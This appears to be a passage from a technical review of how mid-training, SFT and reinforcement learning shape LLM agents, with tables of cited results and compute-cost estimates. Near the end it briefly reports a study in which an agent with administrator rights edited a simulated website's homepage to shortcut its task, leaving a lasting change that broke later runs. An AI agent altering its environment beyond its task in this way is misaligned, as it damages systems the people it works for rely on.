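Both stages also failed to teach the models to call a function only when a suitable one is available, which BFCL measures with its hallucination score. RL and mid-training each lowered this score when used alone, at both model sizes. With both stages, the score was 60.1% for the smaller model and 64.2% for the larger, just below the scores after SFT. The Nanjing study of changing tools found a similar weakness in both its SFT model and its RL model.

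Mid-training seems to have helped most with tools that were not in the RL environments. By the end of RL, the models without mid-training earned almost as much reward in those environments as the models with it, but they still scored lower on all three benchmarks.

### Reasoning data without agent data

Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) has a comparison on a larger model, with 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. After pre-training on 17.5 trillion tokens, Yandex added a stage of long reasoning traces and agent trajectories. It then applied the same short SFT to checkpoints from before and after that stage. VitaBench tests interactive tasks modelled on real-world applications:

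| Test | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| VitaBench, pass@1 | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| VitaBench, pass@4 | 36.5% | 52.0% |
| tau2-Bench, pass@1 | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| tau2-Bench, pass@4 | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| BFCL | 67.8% | 69.2% |

The 23-point gain in bug fixing is among the largest any developer has reported for such a stage. On VitaBench, pass@4 rose by twice as much as pass@1. The model could now solve some tasks that it had previously failed four times in a row, so training on recorded data can widen the range of tasks an agent can do. On tau2-Bench, where the model already solved 93% of tasks within four attempts, it mainly became more consistent.

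Before SFT, the stage raised pass@32 on math problems from the 2026 HMMT competition from 24.3% to 96.9%. After SFT, the checkpoint that had been through the stage was only 3.8 points ahead at pass@1. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but SFT apparently made up for much of the mathematics training that the other checkpoint had missed, while leaving a large gap in bug fixing.

Yandex first tried mid-training with reasoning data alone. When both were given the same agent SFT, the resulting model did substantially worse than a 35-billion-parameter Qwen base model on most agent benchmarks. Adding tool-use trajectories closed much of the gap, and the new model matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. Yandex gives no scores for this comparison, and the two developers' models differ in many other ways. The improvement after adding trajectories is better evidence because it compares two versions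 of Yandex's own model. This improvement suggests that a model can become very good at solving self-contained problems and still be a poor agent. Yandex also found that the agent data helped later RL.

It is less clear which data produced the 23-point gain. Yandex reports that adding software-engineering trajectories and related examples raised its "SWE evaluation" by 3 points, and that about a billion tokens of search trajectories raised a web-research score by about 3. If those tests are comparable with the main one, most of the gain in bug fixing came from the reasoning traces, the other tool data or the combination. The earlier checkpoint was not given other training in place of this stage, so some of the gain may come from training on more tokens.

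### How RL changes an agent's behaviour

In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how RL changes an agent's behavior, which benchmark scores don't show. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on everyday office work, such as reading email, searching a knowledge base and updating helpdesk tickets. SFT used 892 successful trajectories from a stronger model, and RL used 343 tasks. They compared 100 trajectories from before RL with 100 from after.

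In a simple harness called ZeroClaw, the general-purpose command shell's share of tool calls fell from 22.6% to 13.9% overall, and from 13.2% to 5.6% in successful runs. The model used tools built for the service it was working with more often.

In the more complicated Codex harness, the researchers measured several habits:

- Self-verification is the share of changes that the agent checks by reading back from the same service, for example by listing the tickets after creating one.
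- Tool coverage is the share of attempts that use every service the task requires, on tasks that need at least three.
- Error recovery is the share of attempts that still complete the task after a command has failed.

All three improved with RL, but error recovery was still the weakest. Yu and colleagues suspect that error recovery is hard to learn through RL alone and that developers may need data made specifically to teach it.

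However, their measure can't isolate recovery, because a model that gets better at the tasks for any reason will complete more of the ones in which a command failed. Those tasks may also be harder than average, which would lower the score. A fairer test would start both models from the same state after a failed command and compare how often they recover.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, ran that test on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after GRPO. One task was writing code over several turns and the other was FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid. They gave both versions of the model the same history and compared the quality of their next actions. To test recovery, they inserted a wrong action just beforehand:

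| Measure | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| RL model's next action is better, ordinary situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| RL model's next action is better, after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Task completed after an error, before RL | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Task completed after an error, after RL | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Judged on single steps, the RL model was no better than the original and perhaps slightly worse. Its advantage appeared after errors and late in an attempt. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while average step quality fell by 0.10. In the leap-year bug fix, RL of this kind might do nothing to prevent the careless first edit, but the agent would be more likely to repair it after the test failed.

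This is almost the opposite of the Kimi-Dev result, where training on single responses mainly improved the agent's first fixes. An agent needs both abilities, which is a good reason to use both kinds of training.

Relying on recovery is a weakness when turns are limited. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the RL model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. An agent that handles payments or edits a live database may not get a chance to correct its first action. Zhu and colleagues suggest varying the number of turns during RL, which improved results across different turn limits and reduced the decline in single-step performance.

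Yu and colleagues also trained two agents on the same tasks with the same recipe, one using only ZeroClaw and the other using three harnesses. In Codex, the untrained model scored 12.2%, the ZeroClaw agent 16.8% and the three-harness agent 32.5%. The experiment by Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA had left open whether its gains came from more trajectories or more harnesses, and this result suggests that more harnesses were responsible. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT and RL. Codex was also one of the three training harnesses, so the result is stronger evidence that agents benefit from practising in the harness they are tested in than that they adapt to a new one. The three-harness agent also beat the ZeroClaw-only agent in ZeroClaw itself, by 48.5% to 46.0%.

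### Does RL create ability or sharpen it?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL gives a model new abilities. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) recounts that Yang Yue and colleagues started much of the argument. They compared RL-trained models with the original models, giving both more and more attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models did far better with one attempt, but the original models often caught up when given enough attempts. This evidence suggests that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

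Other experiments suggested the opposite. In one that Qu describes, researchers taught a model two functions separately, and it then learned through RL to apply one to the result of the other. The word-problem study may reconcile these results. In that study, RL made the model more reliable on problems that pre-training had covered well and helped it solve more of the problems just beyond them. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary mathematics and coding tests mostly contain material that models already know.

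Agents complicate the question because extra attempts can't always replace extra steps. Suppose an agent has to name the nationality of a film's director. It must search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. If each attempt allows only one search, more attempts won't help.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions like this. They trained one version with SFT and another with GRPO on the same 200 problems, then gave each model 64 attempts per question with up to five searches. The figures are the number of questions, out of 100, that each model solved at least once:

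| Type of question | Original model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A search that depends on an earlier one | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the gap between the RL model and the original model grew as the models made more attempts, whereas Yang Yue's group had found that it closed. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do and that imitation reduces it.

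The numbers are too small for such a firm conclusion. RL gained five questions of this type and lost one. If RL made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. SFT gained three and lost seven, which could also easily be chance. Comparing the two models directly gives stronger evidence of a difference, because only the RL model solved nine of the questions and only the SFT model solved one. But the researchers built the SFT trajectories from the dataset's notes on which passages contained the answer, so they poorly represent recordings of an agent that had to search.

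Zhu and colleagues also found that RL models stayed ahead on four tasks as the number of attempts grew. They suggest that RL can do this by changing ordinary steps only a little. They found that the original model was nearly as likely to take each of the RL model's actions as its own, but complete successful attempts were far more probable under the RL model.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a task takes 50 correct steps in a row, and RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95%. The chance of completing the task is then

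$$0.80^{50} \approx 0.0014\% \text{ before RL} \qquad\qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 7.7\% \text{ after RL}$$

With 64 attempts, the original model would solve the task about 0.1% of the time and the RL model about 99%. RL has only made each step more reliable, but the agent can now solve a task it almost never solved before. In long tasks, whether RL seems to sharpen an existing ability or create a new one depends largely on whether one looks at individual steps or whole attempts. Real agents can also repair mistakes, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that much of the improvement comes from better repair.

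In Yu and colleagues' office tasks, comparing success over several attempts also doesn't show clearly whether RL adds capabilities or sharpens existing ones. In the benchmark's standard harness, RL raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%, but the share solved at least once rose only from 52.1% to 55.9%, which looks like sharpening. In the Codex harness, where the tasks were harder for the model, the share solved at least once rose much more, from 35.4% to 51.5%.

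Qu argues that the capabilities each stage adds depend on what the model can already do. A model that sometimes produces a complete solution can learn through RL to do so more often. A model that has every necessary skill but never combines them may earn no reward. A model that lacks one of the skills probably needs more training data before RL.

Qu tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 52814 becomes 28145. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 28145 becomes 58145. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu trained three small models on one operation or both, added some examples of complete sequences, and then ran the same GRPO procedure on each. The table shows pass@1 before and after RL:

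| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After the training in the second row, all three models could carry out both operations almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned anything from RL. According to its training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL, which was enough for GRPO to start improving it. The other two models could learn from RL once they had been trained on 100 examples of complete sequences.

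These are toy problems, and RL lasted only 150 updates, so the model might have reached a first success by luck in a longer run. Qu also concedes that measuring separate skills hasn't yet proved more useful than checking whether the model ever succeeds. Still, the results suggest that a model trained separately to find the faulty file, write an edit and read a test log may need some complete trajectories before RL can teach it to fix bugs.

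None of these experiments shows RL teaching a basic skill from nothing. RL failed when pre-training contained almost no data from the new setting, and when Qu's models had practised only one operation. But RL can make very rare successes common, which can be as valuable as a new ability for an agent on a long task.

### The evidence for each capability

For each capability, the table lists the stage with the best evidence for adding it. A developer could also teach many of these capabilities in another stage. DeepSWE-Preview, for example, became much better at fixing bugs through RL alone.

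| Capability | Stage | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic skills and familiarity with a new setting | Pre-training or mid-training | Strong in very small models (Zhang and colleagues), but largely untested in agents |
| Writing correct function calls | Mid-training | Fairly strong: BFCL rose at both model sizes, while RL alone added nothing (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Fixing software bugs | Mid-training and SFT | Strong that recorded data helps, but the size of the gain varies widely (Yandex, Singhal and colleagues) |
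| Serving customers over several turns | Mid-training and RL together | Moderate: better at both sizes, mainly on retail tasks (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Working in several harnesses | Any stage that includes varied harnesses | Moderate: two studies agree, but neither fully isolates variety (Singhal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues) |
| Searching the web | Mid-training on search data | Moderate: AgentFounder improved, while general tool data had no effect |
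| Combining known skills into longer solutions | RL, if the model already succeeds occasionally | Strong in synthetic tasks (Qu), weak in agents (Zhai and colleagues) |
| Recovering from errors | RL | Moderate: a direct test on one small model (Zhu and colleagues), though recovery remains a weak point |
| Checking its own work and choosing specialised tools | RL | Weak: one model and 100 trajectories per version (Yu and colleagues) |
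| Holding back when no tool fits | None so far | Moderate: neither stage helped at either model size (Jiang and colleagues) |

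## Whether early training on trajectories helps or hinders later reinforcement learning

In the MidTool experiments, RL usually improved agents more if they had been through mid-training. But the DeepSWE-Preview team found no improvement when it applied RL to models that had imitated Claude's bug fixes. Developers' reports also conflict. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek described some initial SFT as necessary for RL in its R1 report, while Meta warned in its Llama 4 report that too much SFT can constrain RL.

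Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A model that starts RL with a higher score usually has less left to gain. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) shows this with programs that combine two steps. RL raised pass@64 by 2.1 points for a model that started at 20.4%, and had no detectable effect on one that started at 35.2% after training on more SFT data. The second model still finished well ahead. Early imitation does harm only if the final model is worse than it would have been with less imitation, and some studies have found such cases.

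### Models that needed more training before RL

In 2025, researchers noticed that RL on mathematics problems worked much better on Alibaba's Qwen models than on Meta's Llama models. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that Llama tended to give a final answer too early and repeated itself as RL went on. When a model skips the working, RL has little reasoning to reinforce.

OctoThinker then mid-trained Llama and ran RL again. Mid-training on more tokens, up to 100 billion, noticeably improved the RL results. The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of high-quality text, followed by a stage with a falling learning rate and either short worked solutions, long ones or a mixture. So Llama's trouble with RL came at least partly from its earlier training data, and developers could fix it. However, the added data contained a lot of reasoning but no agent trajectories.

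Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar case for coding agents. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. It trained the model further on mostly code, then ran RL in the harness its customers use. To test whether the further training helped RL, Cursor trained three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, each with a different amount of compute, then gave them the same small SFT set and identical RL runs. Versions with lower loss after SFT had higher reward after a fixed number of RL steps.

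This is evidence that continued pre-training leads to a better agent, but it doesn't show that the extra training made RL more effective. A version that started ahead and gained only as much from RL as the others would produce the same pattern. Cursor also reports that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose throughout RL. The extra training evidently left the model with enough variety to improve, although Cursor had no version without that training to compare it with.

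Yandex comes closest to testing agent trajectories. It took base models pre-trained with and without agent data, gave them the same SFT, and ran RL on both. The model pre-trained with agent data trained more steadily and reached a higher level. Yandex gives no scores, run lengths or number of repeats, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The agent data also included trajectories from Yandex's earlier RL runs, so some of the apparent benefit of imitation may come from that earlier RL.

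Small synthetic experiments support these reports. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used problems that apply four text operations in a row. After a supervised warm-up, a model solved about 40% of them, and RL raised that to about 50%. A model trained with RL but no warm-up stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that a model learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems through RL only if SFT had included some chains of two. Both results fit the earlier calculation that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it never solves.

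### Higher scores before RL, lower scores after it

Most of the evidence for harm comes from three studies of SFT. Kang and colleagues ran the largest, training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with GRPO. They used more than a million GPU hours and repeated RL at least four times for each recipe. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

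Two ways of raising the SFT score were especially misleading about performance after RL. Training for eight passes over the same examples took four times the compute of two passes and gave a higher SFT score, but a visibly lower score after RL. Training only on the shortest solutions also raised SFT scores quickly, but after RL those models scored well below ones trained on a random selection. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but learns less from them.

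Some repetition still helped. In most of their experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. The effect of adding SFT examples also depended on the starting model. With more of them, Mistral's 12-billion-parameter model scored higher after RL, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model finished at about the same level however much its SFT score had improved. This fits the OctoThinker result, since Qwen needed the extra preparation less.

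Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 was a much better guide to the outcome of RL than pass@1. They ranked models by each measure and compared the ranking with the final one, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two orders match exactly:

| What varied during SFT | Model | Correlation using pass@1 | Correlation using pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
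| Number of examples and passes | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Loss on held-out examples predicted the outcome about as well when only the number of examples and passes varied. After enough passes, this loss started to rise while test scores were still improving, and models with a larger rise gained less from RL.

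### Lost variety and lost plasticity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, looked for the cause by taking repetition to an extreme. They trained EvoLM-4B, a small research model, on 100,000 mathematics examples for either 2 or 32 passes, and then ran the same RL on both versions:

| Measure | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training examples | 0.111 | 0.002 |
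| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average on five mathematics tests, before RL | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| Average on five mathematics tests, after RL | 20.0% | 17.5% |
| Average on three general tests, before RL | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Average on three general tests, after RL | 14.1% | 12.2% |

The heavily trained model was ahead on both averages before RL and behind on both afterwards.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If every choice were between two tokens, the model would choose the less likely one about once in 22 tokens at an entropy of 0.184, and about once in 280 at 0.024. After 32 passes, the model's attempts at a problem must have been much more alike. Near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves GRPO less to learn from.

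Liu and colleagues think there is a second problem, which they call a loss of plasticity, where rewards no longer reshape the model effectively. During RL, the heavily trained model had larger gradients (the signals that tell the optimiser how to change each parameter), but its parameters moved less and its score improved less. SFT had also pushed a small group of parameters very far from their original values, and RL's changes were much too small to bring them back.

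A noisy learning signal, rather than a rigid model, could also explain the gradient evidence. The optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by the size of recent gradients, so large gradients that keep changing direction barely move the weights.

Their repair gives better evidence that something about the heavily trained model was limiting the gains from RL. They averaged its parameters with those of the original model, then reset the neurons most responsible for its overconfident predictions. This lowered the mathematics average from 11.8% to 8.1% before RL, but after RL the repaired model reached 19.7%, almost level with the lightly trained one. Averaging alone gave 19.3% after RL. The repaired model scored lower than the unrepaired one before RL but higher after it, which is a good reason not to choose a starting point for RL by its initial score alone.

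The same study includes one test on agents, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, one lightly and one heavily, on customer-service trajectories from a larger Qwen model. They then trained both with RL on retail tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-Bench. The lightly trained agent scored 78.3% on retail tasks and the heavily trained one 70.3%. On airline tasks, which neither had practised in RL, the heavily trained agent led by 19.9% to 16.1%, although the paper's text describes it as behind on both. The paper gives only scores after RL for this comparison, so it is unclear whether RL added less to the heavily trained agent or whether that agent was already worse before RL.

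### Recordings the student would not have produced

SFT scores can mislead even when training doesn't repeat data. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models for a single pass over about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, written by Qwen3-8B. They varied the loss function and then ran identical RL. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the loss function that gave the best scores after SFT gave the worst after RL.

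They attribute this to the distribution mismatch between teacher and student. In the leap-year bug fix, a student might learn to open dates.py as the teacher did, but its next edit will usually differ from the teacher's. RL then trains the student on what follows its own edit, so much of what it learned from the teacher's continuation goes unused.

Their remedy, called PEAR, gives each recorded token a weight in the SFT loss:

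$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the recorded solution, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_\beta$ is the teacher. Token $t$ gets a low weight if the student assigns the rest of the solution a much lower probability than the teacher did. The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.999, reduces the influence of long continuations. The method also limits how large or small the ratios and weights can become.

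The table shows scores on a second collection of puzzles, which the researchers used for RL but not for SFT:

| Qwen3 base model | RL alone | Ordinary SFT, then RL | PEAR, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| 4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| 8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

PEAR helped at every model size, but ordinary SFT was already far better than no SFT. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ordinary SFT followed by RL scored 41.5 points higher than RL alone, and PEAR added another 10.3. Poorly matched imitation can evidently be well worth doing even when it helps less than it could.

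PEAR raised the average math score after RL by 4 to 6 points for three Qwen models, and by 25 points for a fourth that had already been trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to a larger mismatch. Weighting each token only by its own probability ratio, ignoring the tokens after it, did worse than ordinary SFT on three of four models.

The PEAR paper doesn't test the method on agents, and its settings might not carry over to them. A discount of 0.999 multiplies the weight of a token 10,000 tokens before the end by about 0.00005, and agent trajectories are often longer than 10,000 tokens. The early searches in a long bug fix could therefore have almost no influence on training.

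### Why developers limit trajectories and vary their sources

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA cite all three studies as a reason to keep trajectories to 10–15% of their mid-training blend, since a larger share could act like a very long SFT stage. They report that very long SFT has reduced the gains from RL in their own training, but give no figures. Their trajectories use the same chat format as SFT data, while everything else in the blend keeps its natural format. They also hope mid-training can teach much of what SFT teaches, so that SFT can stay short.

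This is a sensible precaution, but the three studies don't test it. They cover SFT on fairly small datasets, mostly in mathematics and logic, and the clearest harm came from repeating the data many times. NVIDIA's longest run used each trajectory only 1.3 times on average. *daVinci-Dev* used five passes of SFT and *ZGCM-1* used ten, which look riskier by this standard.

Uniform data is a more plausible danger for mid-training. A large corpus from one teacher in one harness could teach the model a single way of working, even if no trajectory appeared twice. Drawing on many harnesses, tasks and teachers should make that less likely, and Kang and colleagues' result with short solutions suggests that variety in the data is worth preserving. However, NVIDIA varied its harnesses to help agents work in more of them, and nobody has shown that this variety also helps RL.

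The scores after SFT are some evidence that mid-training did not badly narrow the model's behaviour. After 500 billion tokens of NVIDIA's mid-training, the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts was 2.3 to 4.7 points higher on all four benchmarks. If the behaviour had narrowed badly, that share should have fallen or stayed flat while pass@1 rose. But the tests allowed only three or eight attempts per task, far fewer than the 64 used in mathematics, where the same measure predicted the outcome of RL so well.

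### NVIDIA's 20 steps of RL

Singhal and colleagues also ran RL directly on two versions of their 30-billion-parameter model, one with 100 billion tokens of mid-training and one without. Both had first gone through the same 100 billion tokens of SFT. RL consisted of 20 GRPO updates on 14 kinds of task, including tool use, coding and reasoning, with 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks per update. These are the pass@1 scores:

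| Benchmark and model | Before RL | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, no mid-training | 61.2% | 60.4% | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-trained | 63.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| Terminal-Bench, no mid-training | 23.0% | 24.7% | 22.9% | 20.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, mid-trained | 24.2% | 23.5% | 24.4% | 23.2% |

In a single RL run of each version, the mid-trained model kept its lead of about two points on SWE-bench Verified, but neither model improved. The learning rate was still warming up for the first ten of the 20 steps. The researchers say that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain from RL, and conclude only that the lead lasts through the start of RL.

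RL went a little more smoothly for the mid-trained model. It earned 4.3% more reward, wrote 12% less text per attempt and broke the required format in 0.03% of attempts, compared with 0.34% for the other model. Together these differences made RL about 15% faster per attempt.

Two design choices make the run less informative than a longer version could be. The researchers kept only tasks that both models solved sometimes but not always. This avoided tasks from which one model could learn nothing, but it also removed tasks that only the mid-trained model could occasionally solve, which are where mid-training should help RL most. They also used the longer of their two SFT runs, although a main argument for mid-training is that it allows SFT to be short.

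They report that they struggled to get clear gains from RL on top of strong SFT at this model size, and that RL on their 120-billion-parameter model took too much compute. The long SFT might have left little room for RL to improve the model, but the experiment can't test that.

### Which conditions separate help from harm

Whether early training on trajectories helps later RL seems to depend on whether the model already succeeds sometimes at the tasks it will practise in RL. If it almost never does, some imitation is very likely to help, even if the trajectories are a poor match. Qu proposes judging mid-training by whether it gets the model to a point where RL can work, instead of by the model's score immediately afterwards.

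Once the model succeeds fairly often, further imitation is riskier. The evidence of harm is strongest for many passes over the same data, and weaker but still credible for narrow data and for solutions the model would be unlikely to write itself. If pass@1 rises while pass@64 falls, that would be a good reason to stop imitation and begin RL. Checking this takes more compute for agents than for mathematics, because each of the 64 attempts may take dozens of steps.

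Agentic mid-training remains largely untested. The studies that found harm examined SFT, while *OctoThinker* and Cursor examined mid-training on data that was mostly not trajectories. A proper test would start from one base model and vary only the share of trajectories in mid-training, perhaps 0%, 10% and 50% of a fixed number of tokens. Each version would then get the same short SFT and the same RL on full agent tasks, repeated several times and continued until the scores stopped rising.

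If the versions trained on trajectories kept the same lead throughout RL, trajectories would have given the model a head start that RL preserves. If the version without trajectories caught up, trajectories would only have reduced the amount of RL needed. If the lead grew, trajectories would have made RL itself more effective. And if the 50% version began ahead of the 10% version but finished behind it, developers would have the direct evidence they now lack for keeping the share of trajectories small.

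## What each route costs

Even if training on recorded trajectories only reduced the amount of RL a model needs, it would be worthwhile if it cost less than the RL it replaced. *daVinci-Dev* predicts that it will, and describes mid-training as more scalable than relying solely on expensive RL. But the paper includes no RL runs, so it has no RL cost to compare with its own. A rough calculation shows that either route can be cheaper, depending mainly on how long the RL run lasts.

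### Counting operations

Researchers usually measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A model with $P$ parameters needs about $2P$ operations to read or write one token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about $2P$ operations to make the prediction and another $4P$ to work out how to change each parameter, or about $6P$ in total.

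In RL, the model generates each token and then trains on it, which takes about $8P$. For $T$ tokens of mid-training, and for RL with $S$ steps, $G$ attempts per step and $L$ tokens per attempt, the costs are

$$C_{\text{mid}} \approx 6PT \qquad\qquad C_{\text{RL}} \approx 8P \cdot S \cdot G \cdot L$$

*daVinci-Dev* used 73.1 billion tokens of mid-training. The table compares that with other kinds of training for a model with 32 billion parameters. The two assumed RL runs have 4,096 attempts per step and 50,000 tokens per attempt. The DeepSWE-Preview row uses that model's real number of attempts but assumes the same length:

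| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on *daVinci-Dev*'s passing rollouts, five passes | 3.5B | $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| DeepSWE-Preview's RL run | 5.1B | $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Assumed RL run, 100 steps | 20.5B | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| *daVinci-Dev*'s mid-training | 73.1B | $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Assumed RL run, 1,000 steps | 204.8B | $5.2 \times 10^{22}$ |

The 1,000-step reinforcement learning run costs nearly four times as much as the mid-training, and the 100-step run costs a little over a third as much. The two routes cost the same at about 268 reinforcement learning steps.

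SFT uses by far the least compute. It took the 32-billion-parameter *daVinci-Dev* model to 53.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding mid-training raised the score by 3.1 points but used about 21 times as much compute as SFT. DeepSWE-Preview's full RL run probably used about a tenth as much compute as the mid-training and raised the model's score by 19 points, but from a much lower starting score, where gains come more easily.

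The break-even point comes much sooner when attempts are longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes rollouts that can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens per attempt, RL would have used more compute than the mid-training after only 67 steps. The formulas also leave out most of the compute for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the formulas underestimate the compute for long attempts the most.

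For models that use only part of their network for each token, $P$ counts only the active parameters. NVIDIA's smaller model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so Singhal and colleagues needed about $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train it on 500 billion tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model that uses its whole network needs more than that for 73.1 billion tokens. The larger NVIDIA model uses about 12 billion parameters per token, and training it on 280 billion tokens took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

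RL also takes more compute when the model rarely succeeds. Developers can skip the update for a group of attempts that all fail, but they have already spent the compute to generate it. At a 1% success rate, only about 15% of groups of 16 contain a success. Including the generation of failed groups, each token used for training then takes about $19.5P$ of compute, compared with $8P$ if no groups were discarded. At a 10% success rate, it takes about $8.5P$. Early imitation that raises the success rate from 1% to 10% could therefore cut RL compute by more than half through this effect alone.

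Using a model to judge the attempts takes more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) counts judging separately from generating attempts and updating the model. If the judge were the same size as the student and read every attempt once, compute per token would rise from $8P$ to $10P$.

### Slow generation and idle hardware

An operation costs more in RL than in mid-training because the hardware spends more of its time waiting. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a recorded sequence at once. During generation, the model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each one. Generating many attempts together lets them share each fetch, but generation still uses much less of the chip's capacity than training does.

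Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pre-training and SFT achieve 15–35% of a chip's theoretical speed. For RL they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. These are assumptions rather than measurements, and the two RL ranges differ enough to change the result considerably. The table applies values from those ranges to the worked example, using their figures for Nvidia's H800 chip and the midpoint of their price range, $2.25 an hour:

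| Run | Share of peak speed | Chip-hours | Cost | RL steps for the same money as mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, 73.1B tokens | 25% | 15,800 | $35,000 | |
| RL, 1,000 steps | 25% | 58,900 | $133,000 | 268 |
| RL, 1,000 steps | 12.5% | 117,800 | $265,000 | 134 |
| RL, 1,000 steps | 5% | 294,500 | $663,000 | 54 |

When hardware throughput is lower, even a fairly short RL run costs as much as the mid-training. A 100-step run costs less than mid-training in the first two RL rows and nearly twice as much in the last.

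Tools add more waiting. In the leap-year bug fix, the model can't write step 5 until the tests from step 4 have finished. The chips can work on other attempts in the meantime, but if every update has to wait for all 4,096 attempts, the slowest test suite delays the update. Developers can avoid this by letting generation and training run independently. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which generators add finished attempts to a shared store, the trainer draws from it, and the generators load new parameters from time to time. This keeps the hardware busier, but the model trains partly on attempts from a slightly older version of itself.

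### Building and hosting environments

The assumed 1,000-step run makes about 4.1 million attempts, and each needs its own copy of a working environment. If each attempt took ten minutes, the run would use about 680,000 container-hours. At an assumed ten cents an hour, that would cost $68,000, about twice the cost of the chips for mid-training. *daVinci-Dev* also needed environments to record its teacher's rollouts, but it kept only about 74,000 of them.

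Commercial developers work at a larger scale. Simon Willison quotes Cursor as saying that teaching its model to call tools required "hundreds of thousands of concurrent sandboxed coding environments". Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments over the next year. Epoch AI, the research group where Denain works, estimates that OpenAI spent about half that amount on the final training of its released models in 2024.

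Environments also need maintenance, because agents damage them. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) gave agents administrator rights in a simulated company website. One agent edited the homepage to link directly to the order form instead of finding the form through the catalogue. The edit remained after the attempt ended and made later agents fail. Developers have to restrict what agents can change or restore the environment after each attempt.

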